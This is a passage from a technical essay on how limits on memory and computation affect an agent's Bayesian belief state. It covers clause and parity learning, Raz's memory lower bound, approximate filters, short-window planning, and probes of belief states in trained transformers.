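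A small case with two-term clauses shows how this works. No setting of x₁ and x₂ satisfies all of "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". Adding "or y" to each clause leaves four satisfying settings of x₁, x₂ and y, all with y true. Removing the fourth clause allows a fifth, in which x₁ and x₂ are true and y is false. Learning that y is true then rules out this fifth setting.

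Running a fast version of this agent on both histories and comparing the results would quickly determine whether G has a solution. Deciding that a formula has no solution is coNP-complete, so unless P = NP, no agent can both keep its memory at the minimum and update it in polynomial time. Karp and Lipton's theorem implies that preparing the agent for a particular number of bits doesn't help in general either, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

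This doesn't mean the comparison takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared a day later, also refutes it. But neither result gives a polynomial-time method, and OpenAI's has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

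An agent can avoid the hard comparison by keeping a list of the clauses it knows to be true. Adding a clause takes almost no time, but the list wastes memory because many different lists allow the same settings. The waste is limited, because a hundred bits give about 64 million clauses of at most four terms, and an agent can mark which ones it has learned in eight megabytes. The minimum memory needed is at least about half a megabyte. This is because 3.9 million of the clauses have four terms and no "not", and any two different collections of these allow different sets of settings. Turning off only the four bits in one such clause violates that clause and none of the others.

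The list therefore takes at most about sixteen times the smallest possible memory. The list also determines the posterior, so an agent that keeps it still has an implicit posterior. The limit on computing has made the agent's memory more redundant without removing any information about the hidden state.

### Reliable parity readings

The conflict disappears with the reliable parity sensor mentioned earlier, whose readings are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. When the sensor picks a random group of the hidden bits for each reading, theorists call the task of finding the bits from the readings parity learning.

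With three bits, the agent might learn that exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and then that exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. Only 010 and 101 remain, which is the posterior that three clauses produced in the earlier example. The agent can discover by simple algebra that a later reading about x₁ and x₃ would add nothing, because adding the two equations cancels x₂ and shows that x₁ and x₃ are equal.

Gaussian elimination solves such equations quickly and can also put them into a standard form that depends only on which settings remain, not on which readings eliminated the others. An agent that stores this form has one memory state per posterior, so the problem that was coNP-hard for clauses is easy here. The agent can also easily use the form to compute the probability that any one bit is 1, which is always 0, 1/2 or 1.

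The agent needs more memory partway through than it needs for the final answer. After k independent readings, it can express k of the bits in terms of the other n − k, which takes about k(n − k) yes-or-no entries. This number peaks at n²/4, when k = n/2. For a hundred bits, the agent starts with nothing to store, needs about 2,500 bits of memory after fifty independent readings, and ends with a hundred-bit answer after about 102 readings on average. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) describes a simpler version of elimination that uses (n + 1)² bits, or about 10,200 when n is a hundred.

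Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any agent with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of readings exponential in n to learn n hidden bits. For a hundred hidden bits, the threshold is 400 bits of memory, four times the length of the answer. Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager had conjectured a result of this kind.

An agent with little memory can still find the answer, but only very slowly. It tests one setting at a time against new readings and moves to the next when a reading contradicts it. This takes only slightly more than n bits of memory, but there are 2ⁿ settings to go through.

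Raz's theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. It allows the agent unlimited computation between readings, and the only restriction is that the agent can't go back to a reading that it didn't store. The agent takes longer because it has to wait for more readings.

The first part of the proof considers agents that store equations they know to be true. Suppose there are a hundred hidden bits, and one particular memory state contains twenty independent equations. A reading can bring the agent closer to that state only if it is a combination of those twenty equations and the ones the agent already holds, of which there are at most twenty. At most 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of bits meet this condition, so the chance that a reading does is at most 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. The agent needs twenty such readings to reach the state. Unless the agent has an enormous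 number of memory states with twenty independent equations, it will almost certainly never reach any of them.

The harder part of the proof deals with agents that store something else. Raz shows how to divide any agent's memory states into finer ones. In each finer state, all the solutions of some list of equations are about equally likely. This greatly increases the number of states, but not by enough to invalidate the proof.

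The bound therefore applies to every kind of agent state, whether or not it represents the posterior. It also covers agents that only try to predict the next reading. Raz uses it to design an encryption scheme in which an eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory has almost no advantage over guessing, even after watching a huge number of readings. An agent that stores the exact posterior needs about six times that much memory, and it will eventually predict every reading correctly.

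Going over the readings a few times doesn't help much either. Garg, Raz and Tal proved in 2019 that an agent that goes through the readings twice still needs either about n^1.5 bits of memory or a number of readings exponential in √n. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) proves stronger, tight bounds for any fixed number of passes.

### Noisy parity readings

The situation changes if the sensor is sometimes wrong, say a quarter of the time. Each reading then triples the weight of the settings that agree with it relative to those that don't, and the posterior peaks at the setting that agrees with the most readings.

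After a thousand readings about a hundred hidden bits, the true setting agrees with about 750 of them. A wrong setting typically agrees with about 500, and very probably none of the 2¹⁰⁰ wrong settings agrees with as many as 700. Almost all the posterior probability is therefore on the true setting.

The agent can store the thousand readings in about 13 kilobytes and add a new one in a single step. It can quickly calculate how much more probable one setting is than another by counting how many readings each agrees with. But it has no fast way to find the most probable of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes the brute-force method, which collects a number of readings proportional to n and then tries every setting.

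The errors are also why elimination no longer works, since it adds readings together and the errors accumulate. When a quarter of the readings are wrong, the sum of two is right 62.5% of the time and the sum of ten only 50.05% of the time. With a hundred hidden bits, elimination would routinely combine dozens of readings, and the result would be hardly better than a coin flip.

The faster algorithm of Blum and colleagues avoids this by collecting enough readings that it needs to combine only a few at a time. It could divide a hundred bits into four blocks of 25 and start with about 134 million readings. It sorts the readings by which bits of the last block they include, then cancels that block by adding together readings that match there. After doing the same for two more blocks, it has equations that involve only the first block, each made from eight original readings. There is about a 63%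 chance that at least one of these equations contains only the first bit.

That equation gives the right value for the first bit only 50.2% of the time, so the algorithm has to repeat the process on more than a million new batches and take a majority vote. It can find the other bits the same way. This takes over 10¹⁴ readings, while brute force has about 10³⁰ settings to try. Holding one batch takes about 1.7 gigabytes, compared with 13 kilobytes for the brute-force record, so the algorithm saves computation by using much more memory.

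In general, the algorithm takes about 2^(n/log n) time and readings, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that slightly more than n readings are enough if the algorithm creates artificial ones by combining them at random, but this raises the exponent of the running time to about n/log log n. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, report that both results were still the best known in September 2026. Their own algorithm takes about the same time but solves the different problem of proving that no setting agrees with much more than half of the readings.

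Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the peak of this posterior or has proved that none exists. Cryptographers assume that there is none, even for typical histories, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) builds on this assumption. As far as anyone knows, the assumption doesn't follow from P ≠ NP.

No known algorithm solves learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that replaces the bits with larger numbers, in polynomial time either. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves some versions in time 2 to the power n/log log n, again up to a constant in the exponent. In November 2026, Anthropic found a much faster quantum attack on certain structured versions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a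 statement by a group of cryptographers, the company found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream system of this type.

Noise doesn't weaken Raz's memory bound. An agent with reliable readings could flip a quarter of them at random and then use any method designed for noisy ones, so a low-memory method for noisy readings would also work for reliable ones.

The other is that the agent's record is already close to the smallest exact memory. Two readings about the same group of bits cancel if they disagree. Apart from that, any two different collections of readings lead to different posteriors, so the only redundant part of the record is the order in which the readings arrived, which takes up about 8,500 of its 101,000 bits. An agent that could tolerate a tiny error would need only a hundred bits, to store the setting at the peak, but it could discard the readings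 only after doing the computation that nobody knows how to do quickly.

### Which way each limit pushes

The table compares the smallest memory that preserves everything relevant in each example.

| Example | Smallest exact memory | Keeping it up to date | Getting answers from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | one opening rate per shop | easy | not in polynomial time unless RP = NP |
| Clauses | one memory state per set of possible settings | not in polynomial time unless P = NP | depends on how the agent encodes the sets |
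| Reliable parity readings | equations in standard form | easy | easy |
| Noisy parity readings | the readings, in any order | easy | no polynomial-time method known |

In every row, a limit on memory favors the smallest summary. When the parity readings are reliable, a limit on computing favors it too, so both limits push the agent toward an explicit posterior. The agent can update the exact posterior and read probabilities from it quickly, and no agent can succeed in a reasonable time with much less memory.

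In the shop and clause examples, a limit on computing favors a larger summary. An agent that keeps the extra counts or the list of clauses still has all the information in the smallest summary. But its memory might look more like a record of past observations than a belief state, and two histories with the same posterior could leave the agent in different memory states.

When the readings are noisy parities of hidden bits, a limit on computing could make the posterior useless. An agent with unlimited time would eventually predict 75% of the readings correctly. Cryptographers have shown that any fast method of predicting noticeably more than half of them could be used to find the hidden bits quickly. If the bits can't be found quickly, a polynomial-time agent that stores every reading can predict hardly any better than one that stores nothing and guesses. Guessing takes less memory, so an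 agent with limits on both computing and memory would then have no reason to represent the posterior, even implicitly.

Nayebi's theorem about betting doesn't contradict this, because it infers that an agent has memory from the agent's low regret, and neither agent here has low regret. Both give up about a third of the best possible win rate. If the hidden bits stayed the same throughout an agent's training, long enough training might find them, and the agent would then need only a hundred bits of memory and no filter.

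## Approximate filters and short memories with proven error bounds

No known method works well for an agent that gets noisy parity readings and has both limited memory and limited computing time. In many other environments, an agent can come provably close to the best possible performance while storing much less than the exact posterior and computing much less than the exact filter. Some methods store an approximate posterior. Others store only recent observations, or a summary that need not describe the hidden state.

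### Splitting the belief into clusters

If the variables in a factored model stayed independent, an agent could store one small table for each. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) proposed a filter that divides the variables into small clusters and stores a table of probabilities for each cluster, as if the clusters were independent. Each time an observation arrives, the filter does one exact update, which correlates the clusters again. It then keeps each cluster's own probabilities and discards the correlations between clusters. Ng, Peshkin and Pfeffer (2002), in *Factored Particles for Scalable Monitoring*, call this last step a projection. For the row of thirty pumps, ten clusters of three take 80 numbers instead of a billion.

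Each projection can introduce an error. In the earlier example, a faulty pump A always damages pump B, but an agent that stores one probability per pump gives some probability to A being faulty while B works. Relative entropy measures such errors as the average number of extra bits an agent would need to record the true state if it designed its code for the approximate belief instead of the exact one. In this example, the error is 0.31 bits.

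Boyen and Koller proved that these errors don't accumulate without limit if the hidden state changes randomly enough. For example, a valve that switches with probability 0.1 behaves exactly like one that has a 0.2 probability of being reset by a fair coin flip, because half of the resets change nothing. After a reset, the valve's earlier state no longer matters, and neither does any mistake about it. If one agent gives "stuck" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, then after the next possible switch they give it 0.82 and 0.42, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth.

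The reset probability, 0.2, is the mixing rate of the process. Boyen and Koller show that relative entropy also shrinks by at least this proportion each time the state can change.

Observations complicate the argument because a single reading can widen the gap between two beliefs. If the exact probability of "stuck" is 0.1 and an approximate filter has 0.2, an alarm moves them to 0.31 and 0.50. Silence, which is nearly three times as likely, moves them to 0.03 and 0.06. An observation never increases the relative entropy between the exact and approximate beliefs on average, when each possible reading is weighted by its probability under the exact belief.

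Suppose the mixing rate is m and each projection adds at most ε to the relative entropy. The expected error after each step is then at most (1 − m) times the previous error, plus ε, so it never exceeds ε/m. With the valve's mixing rate and an error of 0.01 bits per projection, the expected error stays below 0.05 bits however long the filter runs.

This bound is weak for large systems. Thirty independent valves all reset together with probability 0.2³⁰, or about 10⁻²¹, so ε/m is enormous even though the influence of each valve's past fades as quickly as before. Boyen and Koller therefore derive a better bound from each part's mixing rate and the number of other parts it influences.

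If the state never changes, nothing resets the errors. An agent that stored only marginals while learning the three clauses about x₁, x₂ and x₃ would end up giving x₂ a probability of 1/3 instead of the exact posterior's 1/2.

On a monitoring task, Boyen and Koller's filter was orders of magnitude faster than exact inference and only slightly less accurate. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy say its performance depends crucially on whether small clusters can capture the important correlations. The exact update before each projection can also require a lot of computation, and Murphy and Weiss (2001) note that it is intractable for some networks. Their cruder filter stores only one probability per variable. For thirty on-off pumps that each depend on three others, it takes on the order of 480 operations per step.

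An agent with either filter holds an explicit but approximate posterior. It can look up the probability that a pump is faulty, but it may be wrong about how faults in different clusters are correlated. Researchers have looked for similar factored beliefs in trained neural networks.

Which correlations are best to discard depends on the agent's task. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe a method by Poupart and Boutilier that chooses approximations by how much reward the agent would lose by using them. But the method first requires solving the POMDP exactly, which is usually the hardest part of the problem.

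### Representing the belief by samples

A particle filter stores guesses about the hidden state, called particles. The fraction of particles in a state is that state's estimated probability. At each step, the filter moves every particle at random according to the model and gives it a weight equal to the probability of the new observation in that particle's state. It then draws a new collection from these particles, picking each with probability proportional to its weight.

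Suppose a filter for the valve has 1,000 particles, and 500 of them are "stuck". After an alarm, the filter gives these a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.2, so about 800 are "stuck" after the redraw. The filter then moves the particles, which leaves about 740 "stuck", matching the exact probability of 0.74. The typical random error is between one and two percentage points, and quadrupling the number of particles would halve it.

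The filter can still require exponential computation in a factored model, even though it never lists the possible states. This happens when many variables produce informative readings at once. If there are d valves, each with its own sensor, each particle includes a state for every valve. Its weight is the product of d factors, each 0.8 or 0.2, so the few particles that match the most readings get nearly all the weight.

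A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective number of particles by dividing the actual number by the ratio of the average squared weight to the square of the average weight. When each valve is equally likely to be stuck or free beforehand, this ratio is 1.36 for one valve and 1.36ᵈ for d valves.

| Valves | Possible combinations | Particles equivalent to 100 draws from the exact posterior | Probabilities in the exact posterior |
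|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,200 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 million | 30 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |

Snyder, Bengtsson, Bickel and Anderson found the same pattern in a 2008 paper on weather forecasting, *Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering*. They simulated a state made of independent, normally distributed variables, each with its own noisy measurement, and tested how many particles the filter needed to estimate the state more accurately than both the forecast and the raw measurements. The number grew roughly tenfold with every twenty variables, which implies about 10¹¹ particles for 200 variables. Their theory links this growth to how much the logarithms of the weights vary, not directly to the number of variables. A state with thousands of variables might therefore need few particles if the observations provide little information about most of them.

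In both examples, the exact posterior is small. It consists of one probability for each valve in the first, and a mean and a variance for each weather variable in the second. The exponential growth here comes from representing the posterior as a collection of complete guesses, and an agent can avoid it by representing the same posterior differently.

Two improvements combine particles with other representations. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe Rao-Blackwellised particle filters, which sample some of the variables and calculate exact probabilities for the rest. Ng and colleagues sample each cluster of variables separately, so that no particle has to include a value for every variable. Their filter must join these partial samples into complete ones for each update, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy warn can take a great deal of computation.

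### Forgetting with informative sensors

Boyen and Koller's bound relies on random changes in the state to erase old errors. Informative sensors can also erase them, even if the state never changes. Golowich and colleagues use this effect of sensors to show that an agent can sometimes plan nearly optimally from a short window of recent actions and observations.

Their condition, called observability, concerns how much any two beliefs about the present state differ in the probabilities they give to each state and to each possible reading. A sensor is γ-observable if the sum of the absolute differences over readings is always at least γ times the sum over states.

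In the valve example, an agent that believes the valve is stuck with probability p expects an alarm with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so γ is 0.6. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of 1/2. If a sensor has fewer possible readings than there are states, no positive γ satisfies the condition, because some pair of different beliefs assigns the same probabilities to the readings.

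Suppose one agent has the exact belief, another starts from a wrong one, and both see the same readings. On average, each reading reduces the relative entropy between their beliefs by exactly the relative entropy between their predictions for that reading. A reading therefore brings the beliefs closer, on average, whenever the predictions differ. If the predictions are nearly the same, observability implies that the beliefs are already close.

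This argument alone gives only a slow rate of convergence, because relative entropy can be large when two beliefs differ only about an improbable state. Even-Dar and colleagues used it in 2007 to prove that the error falls polynomially. A window based on that rate would have to be longer than the whole task, because planning over many steps requires a very small error at each one. Golowich and colleagues also take account of how much the relative entropy varies from one possible reading to another, and prove that the error falls exponentially. In their informal statement, an agent that starts with equal probabilities for all S states and then runs the Bayesian filter for t steps has an expected error of at most

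(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S

The error is again the sum of the differences between the probabilities. With 100 states and a γ of 1/2, the bound falls below 0.01 after 143 steps.

The full proof has γ⁴/2⁴⁰ in place of γ⁴, which raises the figure to more than 10¹⁴ steps. Real filters can forget far more quickly. If the state never changes and the sensor reports it correctly half the time, about ten readings are usually enough to identify one state out of 100.

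An agent can therefore pretend that it knew nothing before the start of its window, run the filter on what the window contains, and get nearly the right belief on average. The planning algorithm of Golowich and colleagues does this in advance for every possible window. Starting from the last step, it works backward and finds the action with the highest expected reward for each window. With S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, the planning time for a total loss of at most ε is

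H × (OA) to the power C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴

for some constant C. If γ is fixed, this is quasipolynomial. It is still a great deal of computation, because even with two actions and two possible readings there are about a trillion different windows of twenty steps.

*Approximate Learning of Dynamic Models* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) had already bounded the error from using a small window when learning a model from a stream of data. The result by Golowich and colleagues applies to agents that act, and it holds whatever their actions do to the state. This matters because a result that assumed mixing would need that assumption to hold for every action the agent might take.

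The planning algorithm calculates beliefs, but the finished policy can be a table that maps windows to actions. An agent that follows the table needs no probabilities. Its posterior is implicit, because its window contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate one. With a flat model, the agent could calculate the probabilities with fairly little computation if it needed them.

### How much the planning time could improve

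Golowich and colleagues also give a nearly matching lower bound on planning time, but it assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Their construction still rules out polynomial-time planning under a weaker assumption.

As in the 1987 proof that planning is hard, the agent sets a formula's variables to satisfy a randomly selected clause, but here each observation reveals the complete state with probability γ and is otherwise random, so the agent often learns which clause was selected. The agent sets a large block of variables at each step, so trials are short and some end before an observation reveals the state. The POMDP repeats the trial enough times that if no setting satisfies the formula, the agent will probably fail at least once.

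A 3-SAT formula with n variables is encoded as a POMDP whose number of states, actions, observations and steps is at most about 2 to a constant multiple of √n. A polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in time exponential only in √n, much faster than OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, whose exponent grows almost as fast as n. If no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time exponential only in √n, planning in observable POMDPs takes more than polynomial time.

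Observability also has to hold for every pair of beliefs, so a sensor that distinguishes every pair of states may not be enough. Golowich and colleagues give an example in which each clause has two states. Any two states produce clearly different readings, but a belief split equally between one clause's two states gives the same predicted readings as a belief split equally between another's. The agent therefore learns nothing from its readings about which clause it must satisfy.

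### Tracking the last correct guess

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single reading is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For the valve, guessing "stuck" after an alarm and "free" after silence gives a ρ of 0.8. If four states produce only two readings, with two states sharing each one, the sensor isn't observable, but guessing at random between the two candidates gives a ρ of 0.5.

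If an agent knew when it last guessed the state correctly, it could run the filter from that state and ignore everything earlier. The agent doesn't know which guesses were correct, but a long run of wrong ones is unlikely. Dobson and colleagues therefore have the agent store the last L actions, observations and guesses, along with about L probabilities for when the last reliable guess occurred.

The agent can compute its current belief from this summary as a weighted average of several beliefs, one for each possible time of the last reliable guess. It computes each of these by starting at the state it guessed at that time and filtering forward. The list supplies the weights, which also reflect any evidence from before the window that still matters. When a new reading arrives, the agent can update the weights from the summary alone. The planner rounds the weights to keep the number of possible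 summaries manageable.

The window is (2/ρ) × log(4H²/ε) steps long, or the whole task if that is shorter. With ρ = 1/2, a task of H = 100 steps and an allowed loss of ε = 1 out of a possible total of nearly 100, the window is 43 steps. Planning time is quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ, though on problems that satisfy both conditions it can be longer than the earlier algorithm's.

The method still works when the filter forgets slowly. In one example, the state always stays in one of two equal-sized groups but moves at random within its group at every step. Half the readings narrow the state down to two candidates, one from each group, so a guess is right at least a quarter of the time. The other readings give only weak evidence about the group. With 10,000 states in each group, each of these readings points to the correct group with probability 0.5025. An agent that starts with no information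 about the group needs roughly 180,000 readings to have a 93% chance of identifying it.

A window shorter than that would lose useful evidence about the group, but Dobson and colleagues' summary keeps this evidence in its weights. An agent using it has something close to an explicit posterior. The agent can calculate the probability of any state with a modest number of filter updates, and a small part of its memory describes its uncertainty directly.

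Decodability is also easier to check than observability. Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best value of γ for a sensor is NP-hard, while a linear program finds the best ρ and the corresponding guessing rule in polynomial time. They also prove that every γ-observable sensor is at least γ²/9-decodable, so their theorem covers every case the earlier one does.

If all the sizes in the problem are at most K and the other constants are fixed, both methods need only about (log K)² bits of memory while the agent acts. Nobody knows whether fewer bits would be enough. Listing a probability for each of K states would take at least K bits, so a short memory saves a lot of storage as well as time.

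### Predicting from a short window

An agent that only has to predict observations may not need informative sensors or random changes. Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2018) that for any stationary HMM with n hidden states, the most recent observations, about log(n)/ε of them, are enough to predict the next one with an average loss of ε. The loss is the relative entropy between these predictions and those of an agent that knows the model and remembers everything.

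The proof works because, in an HMM, the past affects the future only through the present state, which takes one of n values. The past can therefore provide at most log₂ n bits of information about all future observations together. If an agent starts watching now and remembers everything from this point on, its disadvantage at each step is the information that the earlier past would have added to its prediction. These disadvantages add up to at most log₂ n bits and can only shrink as the agent's record grows, so after L observations the disadvantage is at most about log₂(n)/L bits. With 1,024 hidden states, a window of 100 observations loses at most about 0.1 bits per prediction.

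An average of this kind can hide a large error on an important prediction. Suppose a process shows a random bit, then 1,000 meaningless coin flips, then the same bit again. An agent that remembers only the last 100 observations predicts everything except the repeated bit as well as possible, so its average loss is about 0.001 bits. But if its reward depends only on predicting the repeated bit, the agent does no better than guessing. To use the theorem for planning, we would have to know that the reward doesn't depend mainly on the few predictions that require a long memory.

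An agent can also predict observations well while holding an inaccurate belief about the hidden state. Golowich and colleagues illustrate this with a state that never changes and a sensor that is right only slightly more than half the time. An agent with the wrong belief still assigns each reading almost the correct probability, because that probability is close to one half under every belief.

An agent that doesn't know the model must also learn how to predict from a short window of observations. The simplest way is to count which observation follows each possible window. With d possible observations, this takes a number of observations that grows like d to the power log(n)/ε. Sharan and colleagues show that no efficient learning algorithm can do much better in general, assuming that certain problems about random logical constraints are hard. For two possible observations, they prove a similar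 result assuming that noisy parity is hard. A short memory can therefore be enough for good predictions even when learning how to use it is intractable.

### Agent states that are not beliefs

Sinha and Mahajan give two reasons to avoid belief states. Filtering, even when approximated with particles, may take too much computation for the small processors in robots. An agent that is still learning also lacks the model that the filter needs. Sinha and Mahajan therefore study agents that update another kind of agent state and use it to choose actions.

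Sometimes such an agent state works very badly. In one of their examples, an agent walks along a row of cells, each one of two colors. In every cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the start. Nothing is random, but the agent sees only the color of its cell. If it must always take the same action for a given color, the best it can do is earn 1 twice, then lose 1 and start again. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives a total of about 4.0. An agent that also knows the time can follow a fixed list of correct actions and earn a total of 10.

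Their main guarantee covers agent states that satisfy the two conditions for optimal action approximately. Suppose that after every history, the agent state predicts the next reward to within ε, and the sum of the errors in its probabilities for the next agent state is at most δ. If the agent plans as though these predictions were exact, its total reward falls short of the optimum by at most

2/(1 − β) × (ε + β × δ × R)

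β is the discount factor, and R is half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent's own planning assigns to any agent state. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 20 and R is at most 10. If both errors are 0.001, the loss is at most 0.42.

A rounded belief state can satisfy these conditions, and Sinha and Mahajan note that earlier bounds for rounded beliefs are special cases of this bound. But an agent state can satisfy these conditions, like the exact ones, without determining the posterior.

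Sinha and Mahajan analyze Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Under certain conditions it converges even when the agent state isn't sufficient, but the values it reaches depend on how the agent behaved while learning. An agent state that merges different histories can stand for different mixtures of hidden states under different patterns of behavior. A belief state doesn't have this problem, because it gives the probabilities of the hidden states however the agent reached it.

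A designer may also need to use probabilities to find the best policy for a crude agent state. In one method that Sinha and Mahajan describe, the designer tracks the probability of each combination of hidden state and agent state while choosing the policy. The agent then follows the policy without tracking any probabilities.

### The objection that approximation is also intractable

The theorems about clusters, windows and guesses all hold only under special conditions. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 when estimating a posterior probability, and an agent can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 without any calculation by always answering "1/2".

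The formula whose solutions are 010 and 101 shows why. Suppose an agent knows that the formula is true and has an algorithm whose error is always below 1/2. The algorithm might estimate that x₁ is 1 with probability 0.9, when the exact value is 1/2. Any estimate above 1/2 means that the true probability is above 0, so some solution has x₁ equal to 1. The agent fixes x₁ at 1 and asks about x₂. Now 101 is the only solution left, so the estimate for x₂ must be below 1/2 and the estimate for x₃ above it, which gives the agent a solution from three rough estimates.

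The same procedure works for any formula that has a solution, so a fast algorithm of this kind would solve 3-SAT. This applies to an agent whose model is correct, because the state that produced its observations is always a solution. Settling for moderately good bets doesn't always make betting tractable either, because an agent that bets well at every price reveals its approximate probabilities, which could be used to solve the formula.

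Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij raised this point against theories of the mind in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Some cognitive scientists had responded to worries about intractability by suggesting that the brain approximates Bayesian inference, for example by sampling. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that approximation doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the proposed methods can also take exponential time. A sampling method that is guaranteed to converge may still be far from the right answer after any realistic amount of time.

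The objection is correct about approximation in general, but it applies to every kind of agent state, as does the hardness of exact inference. If a task requires good estimates, an agent that avoids posteriors still has to produce those estimates.

Kwisthout and colleagues also say that a better reply would identify the features of a problem that make inference hard, show that inference is tractable when those features are limited, and then check that they are limited in the situations the agent faces. The results about mixing, observability and decodability do the first two. Low treewidth is another such restriction, and so is the assumption that each aircraft produces exactly one radar blip. Dagum and Luby added one themselves in 1997, when they showed that estimation takes polynomial time if no probability in the network is close to 0 or 1 and the number of observed variables is fixed.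 A filter keeps receiving observations, so this result would help an agent with a long history only if the agent could safely forget the old ones.

No single restriction covers every easy case. Suppose thirty independent switches each have a sensor that is right with probability 0.8. Exact filtering needs only thirty probabilities, but the joint state of the switches is barely observable. A belief that an even number of switches are on can predict almost the same readings as a belief that an odd number are, and γ is at most 0.6³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of guessing all thirty switches correctly is about 0.001, so in a 100-step task Dobson and colleagues' method would have to remember the whole history. Their theorem and the one by Golowich and colleagues are most useful for flat models, while factored models usually need restrictions on how their variables interact.

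Whether real environments satisfy any of these restrictions is an empirical question. Noisy parity readings of bits that never change satisfy none of the conditions on mixing or sensors, because the mixing rate is zero and the chance of guessing all n hidden bits from one reading is never much better than 1 in 2ⁿ.

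## Experiments on trained neural networks

The theorems about memory and approximation allow many agent states that work equally well, or nearly so, and they don't determine which one a learning process will find. Researchers have investigated this by training neural networks on output from HMMs they designed. Because they know the HMM, they can compute the exact belief state after every sequence and look for it inside the network.

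### Looking for belief states in activations

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next one. At every position it has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The values of these numbers for a particular sequence are the network's activations.

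Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, introduced the method that later studies have followed. Suppose a is the list of 64 activations at one position and b is the exact belief state over three hidden states. The researchers use least squares to find a table W and a list c such that

b ≈ Wa + c

for all sequences and positions. If the same W and c also work for new sequences, a few multiplications are enough to read the belief state from the activations, so the network holds an explicit posterior. Studies often report the quality of the fit as R², the share of the variation in the exact beliefs that the fitted map reproduces. A perfect fit has an R² of 1.

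Their main test case was Mess3, the three-state process that Marzen and Crutchfield used to study the memory needed for prediction. Each hidden state has its own symbol, A, B or C. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability α and each of the other symbols with probability (1 − α)/2. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability of the A state is 1/3 at the start, 0.60 after one A and 0.73 after two. A long run of As brings it close to 0.82. The reachable beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

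Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol and found the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of its activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training. The map from activations to beliefs still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which sequences, the fitted map sent every point to the center of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone could not have produced the fractal.

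In Mess3, however, a network that predicts the next symbol well already nearly encodes the belief. With the settings above, if the A state has probability b, the next symbol is an A with probability 0.26 + 0.22b, so the prediction determines b. The predictions also stay between 0.28 and 0.44, a range narrow enough that the logarithms a transformer uses to produce its probabilities are nearly a linear function of b. Finding b in the last layer therefore shows little beyond the fact that the network predicts well.

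A second process provides stronger evidence. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats this pattern without marking where each group of three begins. It has 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs from all the layers combined, but not from the last layer alone. The distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later predictions. This doesn't show that the network needed to store the beliefs, because combining the layers gives the linear map more activations to fit, and a transformer can still access earlier symbols.

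### Adding up the evidence in parallel

The Bayesian filter processes a sequence one observation at a time, starting each update from the result of the previous one. An attention step adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In the first layer, the content of each contribution can depend only on that token and its position, not on the tokens before it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a step could compute in place of the filter. If S is the hidden state at the present position and zₛ is the symbol at position s, their formula is

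estimate = Pr(S) + Σₛ [ Pr(S | zₛ) − Pr(S) ]

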